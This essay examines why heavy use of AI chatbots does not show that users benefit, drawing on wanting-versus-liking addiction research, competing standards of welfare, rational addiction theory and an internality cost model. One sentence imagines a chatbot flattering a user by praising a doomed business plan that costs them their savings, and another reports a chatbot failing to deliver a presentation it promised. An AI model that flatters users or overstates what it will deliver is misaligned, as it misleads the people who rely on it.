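# When users want an AI system more than it benefits them: detecting and correcting the gap between engagement and welfare

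## Why heavy use does not show that users benefit

Companies that run AI systems measure engagement by tracking minutes spent, messages sent, session length and return visits. These records don't measure welfare, which is how well a person's life goes for that person. Engagement and welfare mostly rise together, because people tend to return to things that help or please them. But someone may use a system heavily, return to it daily and even rate it well without being better off. Economists, psychologists and neuroscientists studied versions of this problem long before today's chatbots, often in the cases of drugs, food and gambling, and much of what they learned is relevant to AI systems.

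Joan, an invented user, starts talking to a chatbot at bedtime in January, and for a week or two it is the best part of her evening. By March she opens it every night at about eleven and stays for an hour. If she were asked over the weeks to rate the conversations out of ten, she would give them eight, then seven, five and four. She sleeps no better than in January, feels no less lonely, and has learned nothing she can name. Some nights she closes the app annoyed with herself, but she opens it again the next night.

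Joan's neighbour spends the same hour with the same chatbot and loves it, and their usage logs look alike. Joan's story doesn't prove that the chatbot isn't helping her, because her loneliness might have grown without it instead of staying the same. Only a comparison with people who don't use the chatbot could show whether that is true. The log alone can't show whether the chatbot helps her.

### From use to benefit in three steps

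Anyone who reads benefit off a usage log leans on revealed preference, the assumption that what people choose shows what is best for them by their own lights. It is a sensible default. Joan knows more about her evenings than any company or regulator does, and a choice that costs her an hour is harder to fake than an answer on a survey. The assumption also guards against officials and designers who would like to put their own tastes in place of hers. Written out for software, the inference runs:

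1. People use the system a great deal.
2. So they want it.
3. So it is good for them.

People may use an AI system heavily for reasons other than wanting to. An employer may require it. A model that misreads a request may need six messages for a job that a better model does in one, and all six count as engagement. Different measures of use may also reflect different motives. *The Predictive Utility of Reward-Based Motives*, a study of social networking sites, found that daily time on the sites and frequency of checking were associated with distinctly different motives. Someone who checks a site forty times a day for ten seconds and someone who spends two hours on it in one sitting are both "heavy users", probably for different reasons.

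People can want an AI system in two senses. One is considered desire, which is what a person wants on reflection and with the consequences in view. The other is a motivational pull towards a thing or its cues, and psychologists who study reward reserve the word "wanting" for this pull. If asked on a Sunday afternoon, Joan would say that she'd rather read for half an hour and sleep than use the system. At eleven on Monday night, she feels the pull to use it. Her log records what she did because of the pull, and an analyst who reads it as a record of what she wants on reflection mistakes the pull for a considered desire.

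Even after thinking it over, people can want something that isn't good for them, because they overlook some of its effects. Economists call a harm or benefit to oneself that one ignores when choosing an internality. The word is modelled on "externality", a harm or benefit that falls on other people, like the smoke from a factory. When Joan considers another ten minutes of chat and forgets how tired she will be at seven, the tiredness is an internality because it falls on Joan herself, some hours later. Economists can estimate the size of such harms with a formal model of overuse. Internalities can also be benefits. A student who drops an AI maths tutor after two dull sessions may be overlooking how much she would have learned by summer, and then her low use understates the tutor's value, just as heavy use can overstate a chatbot's.

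An internality can arise without a craving, as when someone misjudges how much sleep they will lose by using the system for another hour. A person can also crave something strongly after accounting for all its harms correctly. The difference matters for remedies because better information might help with the misjudgment but do little about the craving.

### Four combinations

Liking is the pleasure a person gets from having something. It usually accompanies wanting, but either can occur without much of the other.

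| Wanting | Liking | An AI example | What the usage log contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | A learner looks forward to evening Spanish practice with a voice model and enjoys it | Frequent, long sessions |
| High | Low | Joan opens the chatbot every night and gets little pleasure from it | Frequent, long sessions |
| Low | High | A chess player enjoys going over lost games with an assistant but rarely thinks to open it | A session every few weeks |
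| Low | Low | A clerk files expenses through an AI assistant because the employer requires it | As many sessions as there are expenses |

A company that ranks its features by engagement can't tell the Spanish learner from Joan, and it will probably neglect the features the chess player enjoys.

The table deliberately leaves out welfare. The clerk may be better off using the tedious assistant, because it saves an hour of even more tedious work. Someone can want and like a chatbot a great deal, yet lose their savings because it praised a doomed business plan. Most views of welfare give pleasure some weight, but whether welfare consists only of pleasure is a separate question. Wanting without liking removes one common reason for thinking that heavy use must be good for users, which is that they would hardly keep coming back if they weren't enjoying it.

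### Reading pleasure from a face

People can want things they don't much like. Laboratory evidence, most of it from experiments with rats and sugar, indicates that the brain produces wanting and liking through partly separate mechanisms, so an experimenter can change one without changing the other.

Rats can't rate a taste, so researchers put a solution into the animal's mouth, film its face and count its reactions. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) describes these reactions. A sweet solution makes a rat lick its lips and stick out its tongue rhythmically, while a bitter one makes it gape. Newborn human babies, orangutans, chimpanzees, monkeys and mice react similarly.

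Rats' facial reactions to taste reflect pleasure and are not just a reflex response to sweetness, as an experiment with salt shows. Rats normally dislike a salt solution three times as strong as seawater. After experimenters used a hormone and a diuretic to drain sodium from the rats' bodies, the animals showed as much liking for this solution as for sugar. Neurons in the ventral pallidum, a structure at the base of the forebrain, had fired more strongly for sugar than for salt, but now fired equally strongly for both. The solution was the same and only its pleasantness had changed, so both the facial reactions and the neurons' firing depended on how pleasant the taste was.

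A rat's reaction still does not prove that it feels pleasure. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, puts "liking" and "wanting" in quotation marks when they mean measurable processes, which may or may not be conscious, and omits the marks when they mean conscious feelings. Nobody can be certain what a rat feels, but Berridge replies that nobody can be certain what other people feel either, and that science seldom requires such certainty.

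### Taking dopamine away and adding more

In the 1980s the dominant theory held that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of rewards. The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson believed it too, they recall in their review of three decades of work, *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024). They expected drugs that block dopamine to make rats show less pleasure at sweet tastes, but the drugs did not change the rats' facial expressions.

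In a harsher test, the researchers used a toxin that kills dopamine neurons to destroy 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the rats' nucleus accumbens and dorsal striatum, two forebrain regions central to motivation. Such rats can still walk, chew and swallow, but they will starve with food in front of them unless someone feeds them artificially. When the experimenters put sugar solution into the rats' mouths, they licked their lips as normal rats do.

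Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, tested whether the toxin had reduced the rats' facial reactions to a fixed reflex that no longer reflected pleasure or disgust. They trained depleted rats to associate a sweet taste with something bad, and the rats came to show disgust at a taste they had liked. They also gave depleted rats diazepam, a sedative that makes food taste better to animals and doesn't work through dopamine, and the rats showed more signs of pleasure. So rats with almost no dopamine could still enjoy sugar, and could come to like it more or less, but they had lost any inclination to go and get it.

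Raising dopamine, conversely, increases wanting without increasing liking. *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* (Berridge and Robinson, 2016) describes a follow-up experiment with electrodes in the same brain system. Stimulation quadrupled the rats' urge to eat but did not make them like the food more. Berridge and colleagues also found that a small injection of amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens, which raises dopamine there, made rats' effort to get sugar surge, but only during a 30-second cue they had learned to associate with sugar. Their liking did not change. This dependence on a cue matters for anything with a notification badge.

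Evidence from people supports the same conclusion, though there is less of it. The 2016 paper reports that when researchers suppressed dopamine in volunteers who had taken cocaine or amphetamine, the volunteers wanted less of the drug but rated it as pleasurable as before. People with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, rate sugar and milkshakes as highly as other people do, even when they are apathetic about getting them.

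If dopamine does what these experiments suggest, a surge of it would make someone reach for the phone but might not make them enjoy what they find there. This goes against the popular idea that apps deliver "hits" of dopamine, which treats those hits as pleasure.

### Where the pleasure comes from

To find what produces liking, if not dopamine, Berridge's laboratory injected minute amounts of a drug into different sites in rats' brains and counted the rats' reactions to sugar. The drug activates opioid receptors, the ones that heroin acts on. At most sites the injections didn't increase liking, but they doubled or tripled it in one spot within the nucleus accumbens, about a cubic millimetre in size. The researchers call such places hedonic hotspots. The corresponding spot in a human brain is probably about a cubic centimetre.

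This hotspot takes up roughly a tenth of the nucleus accumbens. In nearly all the rest, the same injection made rats eat more without enjoying the food more, and in one area further back it made them eat more while enjoying the food less. A second hotspot lies in the ventral pallidum, and damage there can turn a rat's pleasure at sugar into disgust. The extra pleasure seems to depend on both hotspots. Blocking opioid receptors in the pallidum while stimulating the accumbens hotspot disrupted the extra pleasure but not the extra eating.

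Wanting and liking aren't completely separate, since stimulating a hotspot increases eating as well as liking. But wanting depends on a large, robust system that many chemicals can excite, while liking depends on a few small sites that are easy to disrupt. Berridge and Robinson suggest that this may be why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires. It would also explain why wanting without liking is easier to produce than liking without wanting.

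### Craving without pleasure

In 1993, Robinson and Berridge built these findings into the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction. Sensitization, the opposite of tolerance, is an effect that grows with repeated doses. Repeated, spaced doses of cocaine, amphetamine, heroin, alcohol or nicotine can make a vulnerable person's dopamine system react more and more strongly, especially to cues associated with the drug. The change lasts for months or years after the last dose. Because dopamine drives wanting and not liking, the person's desire for the drug grows and persists while their pleasure from it stays the same or fades.

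The theory explains some facts that older accounts could not easily explain. People who have finished detoxification and feel no withdrawal symptoms still relapse months later, even though they may sincerely want to stay clean and expect little pleasure from the drug. Craving also comes in bursts when there are signs that the drug is within reach. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving for most of a long flight, then crave a cigarette as landing approaches.

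Critics have objected that addicts often enjoy their drug as much as ever. Robinson and Berridge agree, and accept that they partly caused the confusion by showing liking as a falling line in a figure in their 1993 paper. Their theory requires only that wanting grow more than liking. In a ten-year study of drinkers that they cite, those who developed alcohol use disorder reported that their wanting increased while their liking stayed high and steady. A falling enjoyment score like Joan's is therefore one sign of trouble with software, but a steady score doesn't rule it out.

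An animal can be strongly drawn to something it shows no sign of enjoying. In one experiment, researchers stimulated the amygdala, a region that feeds into the wanting system, whenever a rat came near a rod that gave mild electric shocks. Normal rats touch such a rod once or twice and then avoid it. The stimulated rats returned to it repeatedly and climbed over a barrier to reach it, although nothing suggested that the shocks had become pleasant. Someone who only counted visits would conclude that these rats liked the rod.

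People can choose one thing over another without reporting any preference for it. In a study of cocaine users, one button delivered salt water and another delivered a dose of cocaine too weak to feel. The users said that both buttons were worthless and that they were pressing them about equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

Most people who try a drug never reach this state. About 30% of people who take cocaine become long-term addicts, according to the 2016 paper, and the 2024 review gives a range of 25 to 40% for heroin. Genes, sex hormones, earlier stress and the pattern of use all affect who is susceptible. So the theory applies to a minority even of hard-drug users, and an average over all users could easily hide that minority.

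Other theories also try to explain why people return to a drug. One holds that they do it to escape withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge reply that relapse often comes long after withdrawal has ended, and that cocaine can addict people while causing only modest withdrawal. Another theory treats addiction as habit in the strict sense, an automatic routine that runs when attention wanders. Robinson and Berridge answer that addicts show great ingenuity in finding money and suppliers, which no fixed routine could manage. That reply is good for heroin but much weaker for Joan, who needs only a single tap. Habit, or relief from a lonely hour, could explain her evening use without any heightened wanting, and a usage log would look the same in each case.

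### Objections

The most awkward objection to studying this gap in people is that wanting is hard to measure separately from liking. *Measuring wanting and liking from animals to humans* (Pool, 2016) systematically reviews the methods used in human studies. Most studies defined the two concepts in line with the animal work, but numerous others measured wanting in much the same way as liking, and the human results were contradictory enough to raise doubts about whether people have two separate processes. Pool suspects that expected pleasantness is the source of the problem. Someone asked how much they want a piece of chocolate may imagine eating it, guess how nice it would be and report that guess, which will follow liking closely whatever the dopamine system is doing.

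In *You say it's liking, I say it's wanting*, Havermans (2011) argued that to validate separate measures of wanting and liking in research on eating, a researcher must show that the two diverge. Scores on two questionnaires can differ because of wording or noise, so a gap between them isn't enough. The researcher must also predict in advance when the gap should appear.

There are two replies to this problem, but neither resolves it. One is to measure behaviour, as in the cocaine study, where the finding depends on button presses and the users' own reports were wrong. The other is that expected pleasantness should pull the two scores together, so when they drift apart anyway, as the drinkers' scores did over ten years, the result is harder to explain away. But a study that finds no gap after asking people only how much they "want" something shows very little. Evidence from subtler behaviour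 is still thin. Some rats are drawn to a cue for its own sake. Heck (2025) reviewed the search for the same tendency in people and concluded that it exists, but that the literature is very heterogeneous and needs better-validated research.

Another objection is that dopamine may serve learning rather than wanting. Berridge (2006), in *The debate over dopamine's role in reward*, lists three candidates: liking, wanting and learning. The case for learning, as Kelley (2002) summarises it, is that dopamine neurons fire at cues that predict a reward but not at a reward the animal already expects. Such a signal would help an animal learn what predicts what. On this account, a separate process of wanting may be unnecessary, because what the animal has learned to expect draws it to the cue.

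Berridge and colleagues answer with three experiments that hold prediction fixed while wanting varies:

- **Levers and trays.** A lever slides out of the wall shortly before food arrives in a tray. Some rats run to the lever and sniff, nibble and bite it, while others go to the tray. The lever predicts food equally well for all of them, yet the rats drawn to the lever will also learn a new task just to make it appear.
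- **Two sounds before sugar.** The earlier sound carries the news that sugar is coming, and the later one comes closest to the sugar itself. Neurons in the ventral pallidum normally fire most at the earlier sound. After amphetamine or sensitization they shift towards the later one. If dopamine strengthened prediction, the earlier sound should have gained.
- **A cue for salt.** Rats learn that a cue means unpleasantly strong salt. Once the experimenters deplete their sodium, the cue becomes attractive on the very first trial, before the rats have tasted salt in the new state. They have had no chance to learn anything new.

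The salt result is the hardest to explain by simple learning, though a learning theorist could still argue that the animal's bodily state affects how much it values the cue. All three experiments also come from the laboratories that proposed the wanting theory, and according to the paper, more research must determine how the brain divides the work. But this dispute matters less than it might seem to whether use shows benefit. Neither theory requires dopamine to be pleasure, and both have to account for the rats that enjoyed sugar but wouldn't cross the cage for it.

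Researchers also disagree about which addictions incentive-sensitization theory covers. Some argue that opioid use doesn't depend on the dopamine systems central to the theory. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, think the theory does cover opioids but acknowledge that this is controversial.

### What carries over to software

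Specialists still argue about heroin, so some caution about chatbots is warranted. Robinson and Berridge proposed their theory for drugs, but they now think something similar happens in some people with behavioural addictions, because brain scans of compulsive gamblers and binge eaters show heightened responses to gambling and food cues. These scans compare people who already have a problem with people who don't, so they can't show whether the activity changed the brain or the brain was already different.

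Parkinson's patients provide a more direct test of cause. Some of their medicines stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and a minority of the patients who take them develop sudden compulsions to gamble, shop or use the internet. The share is about 15% in the 2016 paper, while up to 45% may experience strong new urges of some kind, according to the 2024 review. The compulsions usually fade when the patient stops the medicine. So excess dopamine stimulation can make people intensely want to do something ordinary, like going online. But a drug caused the stimulation in these patients, so their compulsions are not evidence that conversations with a chatbot sensitize anyone's brain.

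Whatever the brain chemistry turns out to be, feeling pulled towards a product, enjoying it and wanting on reflection to use it are different states, and a measure of one is a poor substitute for a measure of the others. Addiction research also suggests a testable prediction. If wanting and liking separate in software use as they do in addiction, some users should feel a steady or growing pull over the weeks while enjoying the product less, a pattern known as decoupling. The pull should increase at cues such as an icon, a notification or the usual time of use, and it should show more in how often people open the app than in how long they stay.

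*The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward* partially tests this prediction on social media by measuring how strongly people reacted to the logos of social networking sites. Stronger reactions were correlated with more wanting (0.21, where 1 would be a perfect correlation) but hardly at all with liking (0.07). They were also correlated with more frequent checking (0.21), but not with total time on the sites (0.03). These results roughly fit the prediction, though the correlations are weak.

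The same study also gives some support to revealed preference. Liking on its own accounted for 5.3% of the differences between people in time spent, and wanting added only 2.1% more. With both in the model, liking was still the stronger predictor. People who spend longer on these sites therefore tend to enjoy them more, but the link is too weak to infer much about any one person's enjoyment from their hours of use. Correlations across people also can't show one person's wanting and liking diverging over time, as Joan's did. Detecting that requires asking the same users the same questions week after week, as researchers have done in a trial of relationship-seeking AI, meaning systems that show personality, simulated emotion and an interest in building a bond with the user.

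## Choosing the standard of welfare

Asking Joan the same questions every week helps only if they are the right questions, and which ones are right depends on what it means for her to be better off. Suppose a researcher knows everything about her spring. At eleven at night she chooses the chatbot, and on Sunday afternoon she would choose the book. Her mood at breakfast is the same as it was in January. She has read two fewer novels than last year and can't decide whether she minds. The researcher can't tell from these facts whether the chatbot is good or bad for her until someone decides which of them count, and collecting more facts wouldn't help with that decision.

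It is easy to make the decision by accident. A company with good logs will tend to measure choices, a psychologist with a well-tested mood scale will measure mood, and both may call the result "benefit". They could be using any of at least five standards:

1. Choice in the moment. Whatever people pick when the product is in front of them is best for them. A researcher would record voluntary use, or find out how much money it takes to get someone to close the app now.
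2. Choice in advance. What counts is what people would pick for their own future selves. The measure is a decision that binds them later, such as a daily time limit.
3. Felt well-being. A life goes well if it feels good to the person living it. Researchers ask about mood, loneliness and satisfaction with life.
4. Endorsement on informed reflection. What counts is what people stand by once they know the facts and have thought them over. An interviewer would show users their own records and the evidence about similar users, then ask whether they want to go on as they are.
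5. Goods that matter whether or not anyone feels them, such as skill and friendship. The measures include tests taken without the AI and time spent with friends.

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose judging AI systems by a broad list of goods, starting with six areas of life: happiness and satisfaction, physical and mental health, a sense of meaning, character, relationships, and financial security. Feeling happy is only one item on the list, so a cheerful user can still be doing badly by this standard.

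Discussions of addictive technology usually give too little weight to people's choices in the moment. In the experiment behind *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants asked for AI conversations more often on the kinds of task where they rated them as more enjoyable and more useful. They also asked more often when a task had a correct answer that the model could help them find. Their choices were therefore informative, though the participants themselves judged what was useful.

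### Four hard cases

All four of these people are invented, and all use AI heavily.

A student pastes each week's maths problems into an assistant on Sunday night and hands in the answers, although in September he meant to do the work himself. A lonely widower spends three hours a night with a companion chatbot, a system designed to act as a friend or partner. He knows about time limits and doesn't want one. A programmer works until dawn with a coding agent, as planned, and would defend doing so to anyone. A woman had no interest in AI role-play until her recipe app began offering it. After two months of daily prompts, she looks forward to it all afternoon.

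| Standard | Student | Widower | Programmer | Role-player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice in the moment | Better off | Better off | Better off | Better off |
| Choice in advance | Worse off | Better off | Better off | Depends on whether she chooses before or after the two months |
| Felt well-being | Relief now, perhaps panic at the exam | Unsettled, because the evidence conflicts | Absorbed tonight, exhausted tomorrow | Her desire alone doesn't settle it |
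| Informed reflection | Worse off, if he wants to learn maths | Better off, unless the evidence changes his mind | Better off | Depends on what she makes of how the desire arose |
| Goods such as skill and friendship | Worse off | Worse off if the hours replace people, perhaps not if they replace television | More achievement, poorer health | Depends on what the role-play adds and displaces |

The top row is the same in every column. Choice in the moment is so close to engagement that it can rarely reveal a gap between engagement and welfare. Choice in the moment differs from use only when people aren't choosing freely, like the clerk whose employer requires the expenses assistant.

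Even in the student's case, which is the easiest, reflection can go wrong. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits. Most felt that AI had made them more capable, and this feeling kept them using it even after serious failures. One woman was relying on a chatbot for an investor presentation that it had said it would produce. Ten hours before the meeting, it failed to deliver, but she didn't consider giving up the chatbot. Some participants also worried about losing abilities. One man had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum. Beacock and colleagues warn that a felt gain in capability may not become a lasting one. So the student's endorsement of the assistant isn't informed if it rests on feeling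 cleverer. To make an informed judgment, he would have to see how he does on a test without it.

For the widower, the evidence on felt well-being is mixed. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked randomly chosen French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The conversations increased loneliness, depressive feelings and objective isolation, and lowered life satisfaction. But *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that companion apps relieve loneliness, and that only contact with another person relieves it equally well. Both could be true if a conversation eases loneliness that night but a month of conversations reduces time with other people. The French participants also talked to an AI because researchers asked them to, whereas the widower sought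 his companion out. Hours of use don't settle the question either. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, though neuroticism, social network size and problematic use were all relevant.

By the standard of friendship, the widower is missing something even if he never feels that he is. Ruan and colleagues collect the reasons researchers give: a chatbot has no fears or memories of its own to confide, it remembers too little for the two of them to build a shared past, and it never has to give anything up for him. *Social Snacks* (Ye, 2026) compares companions to snacks that taste of connection but can't sustain anyone for long. These are good reasons for thinking a chatbot is worse than a friend, but weaker reasons for thinking the widower is worse off with one, because without it he may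 have no one to talk to at nine in the evening.

The role-player's case is difficult for every standard based on her wishes, because the app helped to shape them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that people build preferences partly through the tools they use, and cites experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it. If that happened to her, her endorsement now is partly a product of the two months. But nearly every acquired taste has a similar history, including a taste for the violin. Kanwal and Tran would therefore ask how the desire changed: whether she endorses the change on reflection, whether she accurately understands what happened, and whether anyone manipulated her. These are sensible questions, but a thorough enough manipulation could also shape her answers.

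### Why a habit need not be a mistake

Economists have a well-known argument that even a growing dependence may be good for the person who has it. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, model someone who looks ahead and plans. The person's utility, the economist's measure of how well they are doing by their own preferences, depends at each moment on their use of the habit-forming good, *c*, on everything else they consume, *y*, and on a stock, *S*, that past use has built up. In its simplest form the stock grows with use and fades at a rate *δ*:

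*dS/dt = c − δS*

The person discounts the future at a rate *σ* and chooses how much to use over time to maximize their discounted lifetime utility. If the good is harmful, a larger stock makes them worse off, and they take that future harm into account when deciding how much to use today.

Becker and Murphy call a good potentially addictive for someone if using more of it now leads that person to use more later, which is habit formation. In their model this happens when

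*(σ + 2δ) α<sub>cS</sub> > −α<sub>SS</sub>*

Here *α<sub>cS</sub>* is how much past use increases the appeal of present use, and *−α<sub>SS</sub>* is how much worse each addition to the stock is than the one before. Addiction is more likely in people who care little about the future, and when the effects of past use fade quickly. Nobody in the model makes an error. The model also applies to beneficial habits, and Becker and Murphy's examples of addictions include music, jogging and religion.

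Becker and Murphy also address the fact that real addicts are often miserable. They reply that misery, after a bereavement for example, is often what made addicts take up the habit, and that they would be even unhappier without it. This could be true of the widower. Becker and Murphy compare smokers who insist that they want to quit but can't to single people who say that they want to marry but can't. They argue that both will act when they find a way to make the long-term benefits outweigh the short-term drawbacks.

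If this is right, nobody needs to protect users from themselves. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* notes that, on this view, governments should regulate addictive goods only for the harm that users do to other people. It also tests the model on cigarettes, using tax rises that US states had passed but not yet brought in, and finds strong evidence that smoking fell once a rise was announced. So smokers do look ahead, but a smoker who anticipates a tax can still smoke more tonight than he would have chosen this morning.

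Becker and Murphy's model is weak where it assumes that people carry out the plans they make. Under that assumption, choices in the moment never conflict with choices made in advance, so the model can't describe the student, who planned one thing in September and does another every Sunday. The model also counts someone who gives the future no weight at all as rational, and few people would want such a person's choices to determine what counts as that person's welfare. It is still important for interpreting usage data, because it explains why use that climbs week after week is no evidence of a mistake. The programmer may be a rational addict in Becker and Murphy's sense.

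### Is there a true preference underneath?

When a person's choices conflict, behavioural economists often treat the inconsistency as an error and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this method assumes a perfectly rational agent inside each of us, trapped in a shell of faulty psychology, and that we have no good reason to believe such an agent exists.

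Their main example is Joe, who takes whichever of cream cake or fruit is nearer the front of a cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner is just like Joe but has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly what fruit would do for his health and how much he'd enjoy the cake, but he can't work out from that alone how to weigh one against the other. If his reasons don't settle the choice, he can take whichever is in front, as Joe does, without making an error in reasoning. So removing Joe's errors may not reveal a hidden ranking of cake and fruit.

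The same argument applies to choices made in advance. Infante and colleagues cite an experiment in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungry, picked more unhealthy snacks than those who chose after lunch, even for the same delivery time. Choices made a week ahead still depended on how people felt when they made them, and Joan's Sunday preference for a book may too.

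The critique has limits, some of which Infante and colleagues state themselves. They accept that when suppliers sell identical energy at different prices, it is reasonable to call paying more a mistake. They also allow that a model of two systems in conflict may suit the drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. A user who has deleted and reinstalled a chatbot four times is more like that drug user than like Joe. Also, not everyone who appeals to corrected preferences holds the whole view under attack. *‘On the Econ within’* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), a reply to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, acknowledges that Hausman, one of the critique's targets, doesn't fully endorse that view.

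Informed reflection doesn't have to assume an inner agent if researchers treat it as something that actual people do. They can ask Joan on a Sunday and again late on a weeknight, wording the question differently each time. If she gives the same answer throughout, that is good evidence of what she prefers. If her answer changes with the time of day, she may have no settled preference, and the researchers should report that.

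Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, handle conflict similarly but use only choices. They separate the options from the conditions of choosing, such as the time of day or how a menu presents them. One option is unambiguously chosen over another if the person never picks the other when both are available, whatever the conditions. Where choices conflict, Bernheim and Rangel leave the ranking open. By this test the widower is better off with his companion, since he picks it at night and declines to limit it by day. Joan's choices conflict, so the test doesn't rank her options.

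Because of that caution, the test gives no answer in just the cases people argue about. Bernheim and Rangel consider someone who picks one option the day before and the opposite on the day. Some would trust the earlier choice, because it is free of temptation. Others would trust the later one, because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is near. Bernheim and Rangel say that choices alone can't settle the dispute. They allow analysts to discard some choices, such as those made in confusion, but only for a reason from outside the choices.

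### The charge of paternalism

Any standard of welfare other than what people choose in the moment risks paternalism, which means overriding their choices for their own good. This objection is strongest against a standard based on goods like friendship, because the widower may deny that he needs the kind of friendship that Ruan and colleagues describe. Infante and colleagues give the example of a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate even though the child isn't mistaken about liking it. Someone who wants to limit the widower's evenings for the sake of friendship is doing much the same to a grown man, and should admit to overriding his choice instead of claiming to correct a mistake.

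Measuring welfare is different from interfering with users' choices. A researcher can find that a widower is lonelier than he would have been without his AI companion and still think that nobody should take it away, though the widower might want to know what the researcher found.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler argue more boldly that nobody can avoid influencing choices. A cafeteria manager has to put something at the front of the counter, and a chatbot's designers have to decide whether its replies end with a question that invites another message. Sunstein and Thaler are right, so the current design isn't neutral. But their argument doesn't show that the designers know what users would prefer on reflection, and Infante and colleagues doubt that they do.

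Hausman and Brynn Welch offer a more useful distinction, which Infante and colleagues discuss. Rational persuasion leaves people in control of their decisions, while exploiting flaws in their decision-making takes away some of that control, even when it is for their benefit. By this test, showing the widower the French results is acceptable, and making his companion duller without telling him is suspect. A company that exploits the same flaws to keep him talking also fails the test, and it isn't even acting for his benefit.

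### When people want more than they admit

So far the worry has been that people use AI more than is good for them. People may also use it too little, or hide how much they want it, if they are embarrassed to want it. Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026), in *Demand for Conversational AI*, looked for this in a preregistered online conjoint experiment with 1,989 Americans. In a conjoint experiment, researchers describe products that differ in several features at once and work out from people's responses how much each feature matters. The products here were conversational AIs for five purposes: administrative help, studying, wellness, friendship and romance.

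A product's purpose had the largest effect on interest, with practical uses attracting the most and romance the least. Making a product free increased interest sharply, but less so for friendship and romance. Ash and colleagues interpret this as a sign that these uses have a social drawback that a lower price can't remove.

Ash and colleagues infer hidden demand by comparing people's own reported interest with the interest they attribute to others. Someone ashamed of wanting an AI partner has more reason to understate their own interest than other people's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that respondents rate their own interest in an administrative assistant at 7 out of 10 and guess 7 for others, but rate their interest in a romantic companion at 2 and guess 4 for others. The two-point gap could be a measure of shame. In the real data, respondents did attribute more interest to others than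 they reported themselves, and the gap grew in proportion to a purpose's unpopularity, as expected if a single stigma factor lowers all the answers. After correcting for this factor, they find that a free romantic companion has a positive consumer surplus, meaning that users would gain from it on balance.

The premise is plausible. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) studied heavy users of ChatGPT and the companion app Replika and found that they experienced social stigma. A survey of young adults described in Syracuse University's *Communications, Law & Policy Researcher Examines Use of AI* (2026) also found stigma around using AI for romance.

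The size of the hidden demand is much less certain. People might overestimate others' interest in AI romance for reasons unrelated to shame, perhaps because they have read so many articles about it. That would also produce a gap, probably with romance at the top. The weak response to a price of zero has a simpler explanation too, since many people wouldn't want a chatbot lover at any price. Even where the shame is real, it may be part of the experience of using the product. If the widower would dread his daughter finding out, a surplus that leaves out this dread measures how much he would benefit in a more tolerant town than his own.

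Consumer surplus is also based on people's choices, so a positive figure is compatible with Fréget and colleagues' finding that personal conversations with AI made people lonelier.

Stigma complicates any survey about overuse. A user who says she spends too long with her AI companion may regret the time, or may be giving the respectable answer. Stigma may also make estimates of how common such use is too low. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* finds that 27% of adult American internet users have social or emotional interactions with AI and that a third of them regard the AI as a friend, but both figures depend on people's willingness to say so.

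### A working rule

Every standard can go wrong in a known way, so a reasonable rule is to name the standard before collecting data, and to treat a gap between engagement and welfare as established only when it appears under more than one standard. There are five standards, each with several possible measures, so choosing afterwards would give a determined researcher many chances to find harm, and a determined company as many to find benefit.

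The second standard has to provide independent evidence. A mood survey and a question about regret can both reflect the same embarrassment, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between either one and a test score. Choice in the moment will seldom be one of the two standards, for the reason shown in the table.

The rule will miss some real harms. If a tool slowly erodes a skill that its users never notice or mind losing, only one standard will count the loss as a harm. A developer can still report the loss of skill, and fix it if that is easy, without claiming that users are worse off overall.

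The student's case would meet the rule if he tried to commit himself to doing the homework and a controlled comparison showed that the assistant had lowered his unaided test scores. The programmer's lost sleep harms his health, but there is no other evidence yet that his late nights are bad for him. Someone needs to ask the role-player more questions before her case can be judged. The widower wants no limit and the evidence on loneliness conflicts, so no gap has been established, and a company that restricted his evening use for his own good would be acting on a guess.

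## Modelling overuse and its cost

After choosing a standard of welfare, a researcher can ask how far someone's use exceeds the best level for that person and how much harm the excess does. Economists answer these questions with a model of internalities, which are harms that people do to themselves but ignore. The simplest version consists of two lines on a graph.

### Omar's extra half-hour

In this invented example, Omar talks about history with a free chatbot every evening. He enjoys each chat most at the start and gradually tires of it. Economists measure this in dollars, by what he would pay for a little more time. After *x* hours, Omar acts as if more chat were worth 4 − 2*x* dollars an hour, which is $4 at the start, $2 after one hour and nothing after two. Since the chatbot is free, he stops at two hours.

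Omar forgets that chatting late makes him tired at work. Suppose the tiredness costs him $1 for each hour of chat. The true value of more time is then 3 − 2*x* dollars an hour, which reaches zero after an hour and a half, so he stays half an hour too long. During that half-hour the true value slides from zero to minus $1 an hour. On a graph the loss is a triangle, with the ignored cost as its height and the excess use as its base:

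*loss = ½ × $1 × 0.5 = $0.25 a day*

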